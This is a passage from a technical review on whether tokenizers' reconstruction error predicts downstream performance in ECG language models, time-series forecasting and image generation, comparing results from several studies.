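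*The size of the language model* could matter because a larger one may be able to use a more detailed code. TsLLM's accuracy rose steadily with model size, up to 65.0% with seven billion parameters, but the encoder comparison used only the smallest model. In *On the role of the tokenizer in ECG transformer models* (2026), the ranking of input formats depended on the network. Cutting the trace into patches was the second-best format for one transformer variant, Reformer, but did poorly with another, FEDformer. The lowest-error encoder might therefore do better with a seven-billion-parameter model, though nobody has reported testing this. The quantised code, however, lost more with a larger model, 7.2 points with 360 million parameters against 4.1 with 135 million.

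*A fixed training budget* favours codes that are quick to learn. In Han and colleagues' experiments, one system's accuracy on ECG questions rose from 37% after one pass through the data to 55% after ten, so a ranking early in training may not last. Shorter patches may also reduce the number of training examples. Signals make up about 42% of the tokens in TsLLM's training data. If the ten-billion-token budget includes signal tokens, halving the patch length makes an average example about 42% longer, so the system trains on roughly 30% fewer examples.

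The reconstruction error is also measured before later training stages change the encoder, and those changes can matter a good deal. In *Q-Heart*, freezing either the ECG encoder or the language model lowered exact-match accuracy by about 4%.

The quantised code probably lost information, given that its error was 0.432, but the paper does not separate that loss from the difficulty of training a codebook. Discrete codes are not always worse for ECG questions. *Signal, Image, or Symbolic* (2025) compared ways of giving ECGs to language models and found that ECG-Byte, which converts the trace into symbols much as a text tokenizer does, gave the best results with all three models tested.

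### Other encoders for body signals

Few studies report both reconstruction error and downstream accuracy while holding the rest of the system fixed. *NeuroRVQ* (2025) does so for EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It trained the same network on the codes of different tokenizers and then fine-tuned it to classify movements. Accuracy improved as reconstruction did, most clearly when the whole network was fine-tuned. The range of errors matters, because the comparison includes a tokenizer that may have kept almost nothing of the waveform. Its MSE was 0.946, hardly better than a flat line's if the signals have a variance of 1, and it led to an accuracy of 58.5%. In TsLLM, the quantised code came closest to a flat line's error and also did worst. *NeuroRVQ* chose a task that closely matched the tokenizers' training data, which may have strengthened the relationship.

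In *Hypnos*, Carter and Tarassenko (2026) found a pattern closer to TsLLM's in overnight sleep recordings. They convert eight signals, including EEG and ECG, into discrete tokens and train a transformer to predict the next ones. They varied the length of signal per token from 0.25 to 5 seconds. Shorter tokens gave better reconstructions, but the 0.25-second tokens did worst on the downstream tasks, and accuracy levelled off or fell once tokens were longer than one second. Chance is a less likely explanation here than in TsLLM, because when they retrained an EEG-only version with three seeds, agreement with experts on sleep stages varied by only 0.0004 around 0.793. A score for breathing interruptions in an outside dataset varied more.

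But context length might explain part of the result. The default system processes 512 tokens at a time, which cover eight and a half minutes at one second per token but only about two minutes at 0.25 seconds per token. In separate experiments, Carter and Tarassenko found that most scores improved with a longer context. If they kept the 512-token limit for every token length, the shortest tokens were at a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of their codes.

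*Evaluating Neural Data Tokenizers* covers the widest range of designs. It tested dozens of tokenizers for the firing of nerve cells and found no clear monotonic relationship between reconstruction and how well a frozen code predicted behaviour. Discrete codes were harder to train and scored lower on most measures, as in TsLLM. One tokenizer paired a fixed random projection, which learns nothing about the data, with a decoding algorithm. It reconstructed about as well as the best learned tokenizers. Linear probes recovered little about the animals' behaviour from its code, but a nonlinear decoder did well with the same code. A language model is also nonlinear, so missing information probably doesn't explain the lower accuracy with TsLLM's plain autoencoder. The cause is more likely the adapter, the small model or the short training run.

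## Patch length and quantisation in time-series forecasting

TsLLM's language model only has to read codes to answer a question about an ECG, but many forecasting systems also have to predict them. In a two-stage forecaster, a tokenizer turns the history of a series into codes, a second model predicts the next codes, and the decoder turns these into values. As with image generators, a setting that lowers the decoding error can raise the prediction error.

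The usual score for a forecast is the MSE between predicted and actual values, so the task score, like reconstruction error, measures how far estimated values are from the actual ones. If reconstruction error reliably predicted performance on any task, one would expect it to do so in forecasting.

### Patches and tokens in OneCast

*OneCast* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage forecaster for series as different as road traffic, share prices and Wikipedia page views. The forecaster treats the moving average of a series as its trend and the remainder as seasonal. A small network forecasts the seasonal part as a sum of sine and cosine waves. A tokenizer with a codebook of 128 entries turns the trend into tokens, by default two for every 16 time steps.

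To forecast 192 steps, OneCast puts 24 blank tokens after the history tokens. A small transformer predicts all the blanks at once, keeps the most probable predictions and repeats this for the remaining blanks, normally for a total of four rounds. The decoder turns the 24 tokens into a trend, and OneCast adds the seasonal forecast.

Pan and colleagues varied two settings of the tokenizer, one at a time, for forecasts of 192 steps:

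| Setting varied | Tokens per forecast | Reconstruction error | Share of future tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch length from 16 to 96 steps, with 8 steps per token | 24 at every patch length | Mostly falls | Falls |
| Steps per token from 4 to 32, with a patch length of 96 | From 48 down to 6 | Often falls, then rises | Rises |

The final forecast error did not consistently follow either of the last two columns. Pan and colleagues conclude that faithful reconstruction does not guarantee better forecasts and recommend tuning both settings to balance the two stages.

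With longer patches, the encoder processes more of the series before it assigns each token, and the decoder reconstructs the series more accurately from the same number of tokens (24). But each token can then depend on any value in a stretch of up to 96 steps, which makes the token harder to predict.

The U-shaped relationship between token length and error is more surprising. Forty-eight short tokens from a list of 128 can carry up to 336 bits, while six long ones can carry only 42, so the shortest tokens should allow the lowest error. They often did not achieve it, probably because of the training rather than the code's capacity. Pan and colleagues suggest that very short tokens are redundant and that longer ones benefit from a wider view of the series.

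The share of correctly predicted tokens also has problems as a proxy for forecast accuracy. When Pan and colleagues removed rarely used entries from the codebook, this share rose consistently, but on most datasets the forecast error hardly changed. A wrong token does little harm if it decodes to nearly the same curve as the right one, and a codebook with too few entries to describe the series well reduces the benefit of predicting tokens correctly.

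Two tokenizers can also have similar reconstruction error on the history but very different error on future windows. OneCast subtracts each window's mean and divides by its standard deviation before encoding, and the decoder reverses this. The mean and standard deviation of the future window are unknown at forecast time, so the decoder has to use those of the history. Pan and colleagues trained a second decoder to do this. Their tokenizer then reconstructed the history about as well as a version with one decoder, but had a much lower error on future windows.

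### Coarser rounding, better forecasts

In OneCast, the encoder, codebook and decoder all contribute to the reconstruction error. *Byte Pair Encoding for Efficient Time Series Forecasting* (Götz, Kollovieh and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler tokenizer in which all the error comes from rounding. The tokenizer scales each series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, divides the range from −5 to 5 into equal bins, and replaces each reading with the symbol for its bin.

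They then apply byte-pair encoding, which language models use to build word fragments from characters. The algorithm finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, replaces it with a new symbol and repeats until no pair is frequent enough. A flat stretch of many readings can become a single token. The merging loses no information, because each new symbol stands for a known sequence of bins.

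They compared three numbers of bins:

| Bins | Largest rounding error, in standard deviations | Average readings per token | Size of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | 0.040 | 2.08 | 2,445 |
| 37 | 0.135 | 3.18 | 1,675 |
| 22 | 0.227 | 4.06 | 1,373 |

For each tokenizer, Götz and colleagues trained transformers of five sizes, from 8 million to 710 million parameters, and tested them on seven benchmarks without further training. The 22-bin tokenizer had the lowest forecast error in 25 of the 35 combinations of benchmark and model size. The 37-bin tokenizer had the lowest forecast error in nine, and the 126-bin tokenizer, which has by far the smallest rounding error, had the lowest in one.

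The size of the effect varied widely between datasets. For solar power, the largest model had an MSE of 1.210 with 126 bins and 0.493 with 22. For household electricity demand, 37 bins always did best, but the differences were mostly small (0.150 against 0.158 for the largest model).

The 35 results come from 15 trained models, so they are not independent comparisons. When Götz and colleagues repeated one configuration with six random seeds, the standard deviation of its forecast error averaged 6.7%, more than most of the gaps between 22 and 37 bins on electricity demand. The results for solar power and weather, where 22 bins did better at all five sizes, are harder to attribute to chance.

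The number of bins also affects how much history a model gets. Every model takes 128 tokens as input, which cover on average about 520 readings with 22 bins but only about 270 with 126. With coarser bins, a model also has fewer tokens to predict for the same forecast horizon. Some of the benefit of coarser bins may therefore come from shorter sequences rather than from the rounding itself.

In another experiment, Götz and colleagues kept the rounding fixed and trained models on 37 bins with and without the merging step. Merging is lossless, so the two tokenizers have the same reconstruction error. Merging gave better forecasts on four of five datasets, and for electricity demand the largest model had an MSE of 0.150 with merging and 0.189 without. The exception was weather, where merging packs an average of 23 readings into one token, perhaps too many. The merged tokens again cover more history,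 but reconstruction error does not measure that property of the code.

One way of lowering decoding error clearly did reduce forecast error. A decoder would normally return the centre of the predicted bin. Götz and colleagues instead return the average of the true values that fell into that bin, calculated separately for each bin the previous reading could be in. With 22 bins, this takes a table of 484 numbers. It lowered the forecast error in every case, for example from 0.933 to 0.520 for a small model on electricity transformer data recorded every 15 minutes.

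The codes and the second model's predictions stay the same, so nothing offsets the gain from better decoding. Götz and colleagues fitted the table to each model's own forecasts on the training part of each dataset, so it can correct the model's systematic errors as well as undo rounding. With this decoder, 22 bins did better in 18 of the 35 combinations and 37 bins did better in the other 17.

### Why noise favours a coarser code

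Suppose a series has a variance of 1, with 0.8 from a predictable signal and 0.2 from random noise. One tokenizer reproduces the series perfectly, so its reconstruction error is 0. Another keeps only the signal, so its error is 0.2. Suppose also that the forecasting model learns the codes as well as possible and forecasts by drawing one possible future at random.

With the signal-only tokenizer, the forecast is the signal, and its error of 0.2 comes from the unpredictable noise in the real outcome. With the perfect tokenizer, the forecast also includes invented noise unrelated to the noise that actually occurs. Both noises contribute to the error, which rises to 0.4. Averaging eight draws reduces it to 0.225, and averaging a very large number would reduce it to 0.2, so the perfect tokenizer can at best match the signal-only one.

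In practice, the second model also has to use some of its limited capacity on codes that describe noise. If the fine detail were predictable, the signal-only tokenizer would do worse, because it would discard information the forecast could use.

Coarse bins also make the history less sensitive to noise. If a reading sits at the centre of its bin, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves it into another bin about 69% of the time with 126 bins, but about 2% of the time with 22. Götz and colleagues added noise to the input of their 22-bin model and of Chronos, an earlier model that gives every reading its own token and rounds much more finely. The 22-bin model's forecasts were much better than those of Chronos. The models also differ in the merging step, so the test does not isolate the effect of rounding.

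### Two quantisers for weather maps

The tokenizers of Götz and colleagues differ a lot in reconstruction error, whereas *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two with nearly the same error. Its system, WeatherCraft, encodes each day's global weather (69 variables on a 120 by 240 grid) as 37,800 codes. A transformer predicts the next day's codes from those of the previous two days, and the system feeds its predictions back in to forecast up to 15 days ahead.

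One version uses vector quantisation (VQ) with learned codebooks, as in VQ-VAE. The other uses finite scalar quantisation (FSQ), which rounds each number in the code to one of a few fixed levels, so there is no codebook to learn. Li and colleagues kept the encoder-decoder design and the number of possible codes the same. The errors below are root mean squared errors on standardised variables, and each forecast is the average of eight draws:

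| | FSQ | VQ |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.0664 | 0.0661 |
| Forecast, day 1 | 0.1453 | 0.1498 |
| Forecast, day 5 | 0.3721 | 0.3791 |
| Forecast, day 10 | 0.5474 | 0.5492 |
| Forecast, day 15 | 0.5967 | 0.5967 |

VQ reconstructs very slightly better, but its forecast error is 3% higher on day 1 and 2% higher on day 5. The two methods are level by day 15. The reconstruction gap is so small that it is fairer to treat the two as equal on that measure and conclude that methods with equal reconstruction error can differ in forecast error. Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs for this comparison, so chance may account for some of the difference.

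They do not test why FSQ forecasts better. One possibility is that its levels are ordered, so predicting a nearby but wrong level often decodes to a similar value, while neighbouring entries in a learned codebook may be very different.

Li and colleagues chose the number of codes by weighing lower reconstruction error against having more codes to predict. Going from 18,900 to 37,800 codes a day cut the error by 25%, but doubling again cut it by only another 4.5%, so they used 37,800. They report no forecasts for the other two sizes. Given how the two quantisers' forecasts differed, forecasts from 18,900 codes might have been better or worse than the reconstruction error suggests.

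### Forecasters that read patches without predicting codes

Some forecasters take patches of past values as input and output future values directly, without predicting a code. In *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models*, Yehya, Pantea and colleagues (2026) compared patch lengths in two kinds of transformer with about 250 million parameters each, testing every model on 97 forecasting tasks.

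The encoder-only models process the whole history together and produce the whole forecast in one pass. With 2,048 readings of history, a patch length of 8 had the lowest error on 57 of the 97 tasks. Lengths of 16, 32 and 64 were best on 22, 8 and 10 tasks respectively. Short patches were also better on average, and they were most often the best at short, medium and long horizons.

The decoder-only models predict one patch, add their median forecast to the history and repeat. A patch length of 64 gave the best average result among lengths from 16 to 256. Shorter patches did relatively well on short horizons, and a length of 128 was most often the best on medium and long ones. Forecasting 192 readings takes 12 rounds with a patch length of 16 but only two with a length of 128, and errors carry over from each round to the next. Yehya and colleagues therefore point out that the best average length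 partly depends on the mix of horizons in the benchmark.

These results show that fine units can help a model that uses them only as input, but they do not show that lower reconstruction error helps. The models do not compress the patches. Each patch becomes a vector of 1,024 numbers, far more than the patch contains, so the network can keep every reading, and reconstruction error could be close to zero at every patch length.

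The models with the shortest patches also used the most computation. All models trained for the same number of updates, but each update takes more work when there are more patches, and shortening patches from 16 to 8 doubled the training computation for a fairly modest gain. The training data may have helped short patches too, because half of it consisted of synthetic series built on an exactly repeating pattern, in which even the finest detail is predictable.

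### A tokenizer with less distortion

Tian, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* that a more faithful tokenizer helps. They argue that patches distort the frequencies in a series, because a short patch cannot show a slow cycle and cutting the series abruptly at the patch's edges spreads the energy of each frequency over others.

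The TimeFT tokenizer splits the series into frequency bands, shifts each band down to the low frequencies and then samples it at wide intervals. These steps are almost fully reversible and have no weights to train. TimeFT cut reconstruction error by over 80% on many datasets compared with existing tokenizers.

Task scores also improved when Tian and colleagues replaced the patches in PatchTST, a widely used forecaster, with TimeFT. The MSE of 96-step forecasts fell on all seven datasets, by 2.0% to 10.5%. In PhaseFormer, another forecaster, it fell by 1.4% to 7.5%. With PatchTST as the base model, average accuracy on ten classification datasets rose from 69.1% to 71.3%. On five anomaly-detection datasets, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 82.8% to 86.1%.

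Tian and colleagues also tested TimeFT without its shifting step. High frequencies then showed up as false low ones when TimeFT sampled the bands, which raised the forecast error by 5% to 20%, depending on the dataset. So at least some kinds of distortion hurt forecasts.

Still, the task gains were much smaller than the 80% drop in distortion, and the distortion measure is unusual. Patches placed end to end reproduce a series exactly, so their reconstruction error is zero by the ordinary definition. Tian and colleagues treat each token separately and count a patch as distorted partly because it omits everything outside its own window. Each TimeFT token samples the whole history, so the better scores might come from this wider coverage.

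Comparisons with other systems are less one-sided. xPatch, which uses ordinary patches, had a lower average MSE than TimeFT on the weather dataset (0.224 against 0.232) and on one of the four electricity-transformer datasets (0.354 against 0.358).

### Missing readings

A model that learns by reconstruction may also depend on the kind of gap it was trained to fill. MOMENT, a general time-series model with a patch length of 8, was pretrained to fill in whole hidden patches, and it does over 20% worse when the missing readings are scattered individually. When whole patches are missing, the remaining ones are intact. If 10% of readings are missing at random, only about 43% of eight-reading patches are complete, so most of the input is of a kind the model did not see in pretraining. A low error on hidden patches would not reveal this problem.

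Training a model to fill gaps does not necessarily prepare it for forecasting either. When Götz and colleagues used MOMENT without fine-tuning to forecast electricity demand, its MSE was at least 0.85, compared with 0.15 for their own best model without the improved decoder. The two models also differ in training data and architecture, so the difference in error cannot be attributed to the training task alone.

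WeatherCraft shows how inexact reconstruction can help when data are missing. Li and colleagues replaced one variable in the input, such as surface temperature, with its long-term average for that day of the year. They then encoded and decoded the altered weather map, with no forecasting step. The decoded values of the replaced variable had errors 45% to 77% lower than the averages did, depending on the variable. The tokenizer had evidently learned how the variables are related and used the others to correct the replaced one. A tokenizer that copied its input perfectly would have returned the long-term average unchanged.

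### How much of the forecast error the tokenizer can remove

Dividing a tokenizer's reconstruction MSE by the MSE of the final forecast gives a rough idea of how much a better tokenizer could help. Pan and colleagues calculated this ratio for each of OneCast's nine datasets, and the median was 5.78%. If the errors of the two stages are unrelated and add up, a perfect tokenizer would reduce the MSE of a typical forecast by about 6%. Halving the reconstruction error would reduce it by about 3%, but the change would make the forecast worse if it raised the rest of the error by slightly more than 3%.

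The share was much higher for COVID-19 cases (40%) and Wikipedia page views (47%). Pan and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data and the large number of series. OneCast uses the same number of tokens for 2,000 Wikipedia pages as for seven measurements from an electricity transformer, so it loses much of the detail in the Wikipedia data. For these two datasets, a better tokenizer might make forecasts much more accurate, even if its codes were somewhat harder to predict.

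For the FSQ version of WeatherCraft, the squared reconstruction error is about 21% of the squared forecast error on day 1, 3% on day 5 and 1% on day 15, so fine detail matters most for the near future. OneForecast, a weather model that outputs values directly and has no tokenizer, was slightly better than WeatherCraft on day 1 (0.1444 against 0.1453) and worse from day 3 onwards. Part of WeatherCraft's later lead probably comes from averaging eight forecasts, while OneForecast makes only one.

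Averaging helps because the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible futures. At long horizons, the possible futures differ so much that their mean is smooth, so a decoder that cannot reproduce sharp detail loses little on this score. Someone who needs realistic individual futures, for example to estimate how often a storm might form, has more reason to want a decoder that keeps the detail.

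## Comparisons of image tokenizers: reconstruction quality against generation quality

Like OneCast, most image generators have two stages, a tokenizer and a generator that predicts the tokenizer's codes. SD-VAE, the tokenizer of Stable Diffusion, compresses a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels (196,608 numbers) into a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each position (4,096 numbers). Autoregressive generators predict the codes one position after another. Diffusion generators start from pure noise with the same shape as a code and remove the noise over many steps.

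Researchers evaluate generated images by comparing whole collections of images, because a newly generated picture of a dog, unlike a forecast, has no correct answer to measure its error against.

### Scores for reconstructed and generated images

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is the MSE on a logarithmic scale, measured in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

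An MSE of 0.01 gives a PSNR of 20 decibels, and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30. A higher PSNR is better, and halving the MSE raises it by about 3 decibels.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images. Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, turns each image into 2,048 numbers. The score uses the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of those numbers in each collection:

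FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)<sup>½</sup>)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If Inception-v3 produced only one number per image, the formula would reduce to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. Two image collections with means of 5 and 6 and standard deviations of 2 and 1.5 would have an FID of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

rFID compares real images with their reconstructions, and gFID compares real images with newly generated ones. Lower is better for both. Neither score matches individual images, so a decoder that returned a different but equally realistic photograph for every input could have an rFID near zero and a very poor PSNR.

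Many generators also use guidance, which compares predictions made with and without the class label and exaggerates the difference. Guidance usually lowers gFID. The gFID values below are without guidance unless noted otherwise.

### Why rFID can mislead

rFID tests the decoder only on the encoder's codes, while gFID also depends on the generator's mistakes. Fang, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models*, express the difference as a bound:

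√gFID ≤ √rFID + L · √D

D is the Fréchet distance between the encoder's codes and the generator's codes. L limits how much the decoder and Inception-v3 together can magnify a difference between codes. The bound has the same form as the earlier theorem that separates decoding error from prediction error. The proof of the bound assumes that both sets of codes are Gaussian.

The second term usually seems to matter more. With one large generator, SD-VAE had an rFID of 0.73 and a gFID of 25.91, whose square roots are 0.85 and 5.09. According to the bound, at least 4.2 of the 5.1 comes from the mismatch between the two sets of codes. Reducing rFID to zero would lower the bound by only 0.85.

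Fang and colleagues also varied the size of the iMF generator while keeping SD-VAE fixed, which meant rFID could not change. From the smallest generator to the largest, D fell from 103.6 to 91.6 and gFID fell from 16.6 to 9.8. The decoder made the mismatch between the encoder's codes and the generator's easier to detect. At one of the decoder's early layers, a linear classifier could separate the two almost perfectly (AUC 0.999).

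### Thirteen tokenizers and two generators

In the same paper, from September 2026, Fang and colleagues compared 13 published tokenizers on ImageNet photographs. Each came with two trained generators of the same design, SiT-B and the larger SiT-XL. A 14th tokenizer came only with SiT-XL.

Across the 13 tokenizers, the rank correlation between rFID and gFID was −0.36 with SiT-B and −0.34 with SiT-XL. With guidance, it was −0.30 and −0.39, respectively. A perfect proxy would have a correlation of +1, since lower is better on both scores. With only 13 tokenizers, chance alone produces a correlation this far from zero about a quarter of the time. The results show that rFID was a poor guide to gFID, but they are weak evidence that better reconstruction goes with worse generation.

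The evidence for a trade-off is stronger among tokenizers with similar training. Among the five trained mainly to reconstruct images, the rank correlation was −0.9 with both generators. Among the eight that also used features from a pretrained image-recognition network, it was −0.7 with SiT-XL. Both groups are small, and their members differ in code size and architecture as well as in rFID.

Two VA-VAE tokenizers give a cleaner comparison because they use the same training method and the same 16 by 16 grid, but one stores 16 numbers at each position and the other stores 64. The larger code halved rFID from 0.30 to 0.15, but gFID rose from 8.6 to 15.4 with SiT-XL and from 18.9 to 33.6 with SiT-B. The larger code gave the decoder more information but required the generator to predict four times as many numbers.

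Training method predicted gFID much better than rFID did. With SiT-XL, the five tokenizers trained mainly for reconstruction had gFIDs between 23.6 and 34.1, while the eight that used pretrained features scored between 4.3 and 15.9. The two groups' rFIDs overlapped heavily.

### From reconstruction to generation in small steps

To see where a tokenizer begins to fail, Fang and colleagues designed a score called GAR-FID (GAR stands for generation-aware reconstruction). It takes four steps:

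1. Encode a real image to get its code z.
2. Mix the code with random noise ε to get a·z + b·ε. The noise level η is b / (a + b).
3. Have the generator remove the noise, starting from this partly noisy code instead of from pure noise.
4. Decode the result. After doing this for many images, compute the FID between the outputs and the original images.

At η = 0 there is no noise to remove, and the score is rFID. At η = 1 nothing of the original image is left, so the generator produces a code from scratch and the score is essentially gFID. Some results with SiT-XL show how tokenizers with good rFIDs can fall behind as the noise increases:

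| Tokenizer | rFID | GAR-FID at η = 0.5 | GAR-FID at η = 0.8 | gFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-VAE | 0.16 | 8.87 | 24.00 | 34.06 |
| SD-VAE | 0.73 | 8.27 | 20.43 | 25.91 |
| VA-VAE, 64 numbers per position | 0.15 | 5.51 | 10.03 | 15.40 |
| VA-VAE, 16 numbers per position | 0.30 | 4.32 | 6.30 | 8.57 |
| DM-VAE | 0.72 | 1.09 | 2.12 | 4.65 |

FLUX-VAE has a much lower rFID than DM-VAE, but by η = 0.5 its score is already eight times higher.

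At η = 0.8, the rank correlation between GAR-FID and gFID was between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on the generator and on whether it used guidance. At η = 0.6, it was between 0.78 and 0.89. With SiT-XL at η = 0.8, the correlation was at least 0.96 when any one tokenizer was left out, so no single tokenizer was responsible for the result.

GAR-FID correlates highly with gFID partly because it becomes gFID as η approaches 1. It also needs a trained generator, and training one usually takes most of the compute that a proxy is supposed to save. Even the evaluation is not much faster, taking 82% of the time needed for gFID in one test at η = 0.8. Fang and colleagues present GAR-FID as a diagnostic and say gFID is still necessary for judging final image quality.

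Fang and colleagues also used the partly generated codes for training. At moderate noise levels, each code still corresponds to a known original image, so they could fine-tune the decoder on these codes while freezing the encoder and the generator. gFID fell from 16.6 to 12.2 for the smallest iMF generator and from 9.8 to 7.5 for the largest, but ordinary reconstruction got worse. Since the codes and the generator did not change, the gFID improvement must come from the decoder decoding imperfect codes better.

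### Scores that need no generator

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to imitate a generator's mistakes. *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for quantised tokenizers with a score called pFID (perturbed FID). The method encodes an image, replaces between 50% and 90% of its codes with random picks from the nearest entries in the codebook, decodes the result, and computes the FID against the original images. The number of neighbours to pick from ranges from 200 to 360, scaled to the size of the codebook. Codes damaged this much resembled generated ones. pFID is the average over 15 combinations of replacement rate and number of neighbours.

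Qiu and colleagues trained the same generator, LlamaGen-B, on 11 tokenizers with four codebook sizes. They report no clear correlation between rFID and gFID, but a strong one between pFID and gFID among tokenizers with the same codebook size. Each size has only two to four tokenizers, giving 11 same-size pairs. The tokenizer with the lower pFID also had the lower gFID in 10 of these pairs, compared with eight for rFID. Across all 11 tokenizers, both metrics had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with gFID. With guidance, the correlation was about 0.5 for rFID and 0.7 for pFID. pFID's advantage is modest, and rFID sometimes does track generation quality on natural images.

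RobusTok, which Qiu and colleagues trained to withstand this kind of damage, had the lowest pFID. They started from an existing tokenizer with the same codebook size and an rFID of 0.91. Training on some damaged codes raised rFID to 1.02 but lowered gFID from 13.6 to 9.5 with LlamaGen-B and from 7.9 to 6.5 with a larger generator. Too much damage during training made both rFID and gFID worse.

iFID is a variant of rFID that other researchers designed to predict the gFID of diffusion models. When Fang and colleagues tested it on their tokenizers, its rank correlation with gFID was between 0.79 and 0.90 for each generator separately. It fell to 0.77 without guidance and 0.70 with it when they pooled the results of SiT-B and SiT-XL. A score of the tokenizer alone can't reflect the size of the generator, which probably explains the fall.

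Zhao and colleagues measure how strongly the decoder responds to its code. They start from a random code and adjust it by gradient descent so that the decoder's output approaches a given image. Their score, AvgIG, is the average number of bits gained per step, and a low value suggests token neglect. When they removed the part of their training loss that discourages neglect, AvgIG fell from 0.43 to 0.21 and gFID rose from 1.60 to 2.45. rFID also rose, from 1.27 to 1.89, so in this experiment it would also have indicated worse generation.

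### Two medical studies that disagree

Chest X-rays look much more alike than ImageNet photographs, so reconstruction might be a better guide for medical images. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions.

In *What Makes a Good Medical Image Tokenizer?* (2026), Bubeck, Zhang and colleagues trained ten families of tokenizer at three compression factors. At a factor of 8, the code has one grid position for every block of 8 by 8 pixels. They varied only the quantiser, keeping the encoder, decoder and training schedule the same, and then trained a diffusion transformer of the same design on each tokenizer's codes. They tested the 30 tokenizers on 12 datasets, for a total of 360 configurations. The rank correlation was 0.81 between rFID and gFID and −0.74 between PSNR and gFID, so higher PSNR tended to go with better generated images.

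Chalcroft (2026), in *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation*, found no link between reconstruction quality and generation quality. The study compares nine discrete tokenizers (three quantisers with three codebook sizes each), all at a compression factor of 8, on chest X-rays of 64 by 64 pixels. Chalcroft trained six kinds of generator on each tokenizer and kept the best FID. The rank correlation between PSNR and that FID was −0.03.

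Both studies use the ChestMNIST collection, so part of the conflict is on almost the same images, although Bubeck and colleagues use larger versions of the X-rays. They found a rank correlation of −0.89 between PSNR and gFID on that dataset alone.

*Compression levels.* Heavier compression usually hurts both reconstruction and generation, so mixing compression levels could create a correlation on its own. It doesn't explain the result of Bubeck and colleagues, who found strong links at each level:

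| Compression factor | rFID and gFID, Pearson | rFID and gFID, rank | PSNR and gFID, rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.76 | −0.73 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.88 | −0.79 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.62 |

Bubeck and colleagues conclude that reconstruction and generation quality correlate more strongly as compression increases. This is true for rFID when measured by Pearson correlation, which is how close the points are to a straight line. But the rank correlation peaks at a compression factor of 8, and the correlation with PSNR is weakest at 16. Each row also pools 12 datasets, some of which may be easier both to reconstruct and to generate.

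At a compression factor of 8, the average PSNR of the larger study's ten tokenizer families ranged from 24.0 to 37.1 dB, a 20-fold range in MSE. Chalcroft's nine discrete tokenizers ranged from 28.0 to 29.7 dB, a range of about 1.5-fold. Much of the correlation in the larger study seems to depend on its weak tokenizers. Lookup-free quantisation (LFQ) had the lowest PSNR at every compression level, and its gFID at a factor of 8 was 226, while most of the other families were between 50 and 80.

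Averaging each family's scores over the 12 datasets and ranking the families at each compression level shows how much the range matters. The last column includes only the six families that choose entries from a learned codebook.

| Compression factor | PSNR and gFID, all ten families | PSNR and gFID, six codebook families |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| 8 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| 16 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

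At a compression factor of 4, the link between PSNR and gFID reverses among the six tokenizers. Their gFIDs were all between 48.1 and 52.3, so the order may not mean much, but PSNR would have been little help in choosing between good tokenizers at this light compression. At factors of 8 and 16, the link holds even without the weaker families.

Chalcroft's study includes continuous tokenizers with five code sizes, whose PSNR ranged from 24.6 to 34.4. The rank correlation between PSNR and the best FID was +0.10, and the tokenizer with the highest PSNR had the worst FID. A narrow range of PSNR therefore can't fully explain the results in this study either.

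*The choice of generator.* This seems to matter most. With the same nine tokenizers, the rank correlation between PSNR and FID depended heavily on which generator Chalcroft used:

| Generator | Rank correlation of PSNR with FID |
|---|---|
| MaskGIT (fills in masked codes, most confident first) | −0.4 |
| Autoregressive | −0.1 |
| Discrete flow matching | +0.1 |
| Bayesian flow network | +0.6 |
| D3PM and SEDD (diffusion on discrete codes) | +0.8 |

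With D3PM, the tokenizers that reconstructed best tended to give the worst images. The autoregressive generator had the best FID for every tokenizer at default settings, so the headline figure of −0.03 mostly reflects that one generator. Sampling settings also matter. D3PM normally takes 1,000 steps, but after Chalcroft tuned the number of steps and the sampling temperature for the three tokenizers with 1,024 codes, their FIDs fell from 0.44–1.30 to 0.09–0.15, and most of the difference between tokenizers disappeared.

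The generator may also explain why Bubeck and colleagues found such a strong link. Their diffusion model predicts the continuous vectors that the encoder outputs before quantisation, not codebook entries, and these vectors have the same shape for every family at a given compression level. The tokenizer with residual quantisation, for example, uses 56 bits for each position, compared with 14 for an ordinary codebook. Its decoder benefits from the extra bits, but the generator doesn't have to choose from a longer list, as Chalcroft's discrete generators do when the codebook grows. This explanation fits both studies, but neither tested it.

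With only nine tokenizers, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.7 to +0.65. Chalcroft's result therefore doesn't rule out a moderately strong link, though it is hard to reconcile with the −0.89 that Bubeck and colleagues found on ChestMNIST. Their 360 configurations come from only 30 tokenizers and one generator design, so they provide fewer than 360 independent observations.

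The feature extractor may also affect the measured correlation between reconstruction and generation. rFID and gFID both use Inception-v3, which was trained on ordinary photographs. Bubeck and colleagues repeated the measurements with classifiers trained on each medical dataset. When the ten families are ranked by median score, the correlations at factors of 4, 8 and 16 are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 with these classifiers, compared with 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 with the ordinary FID.

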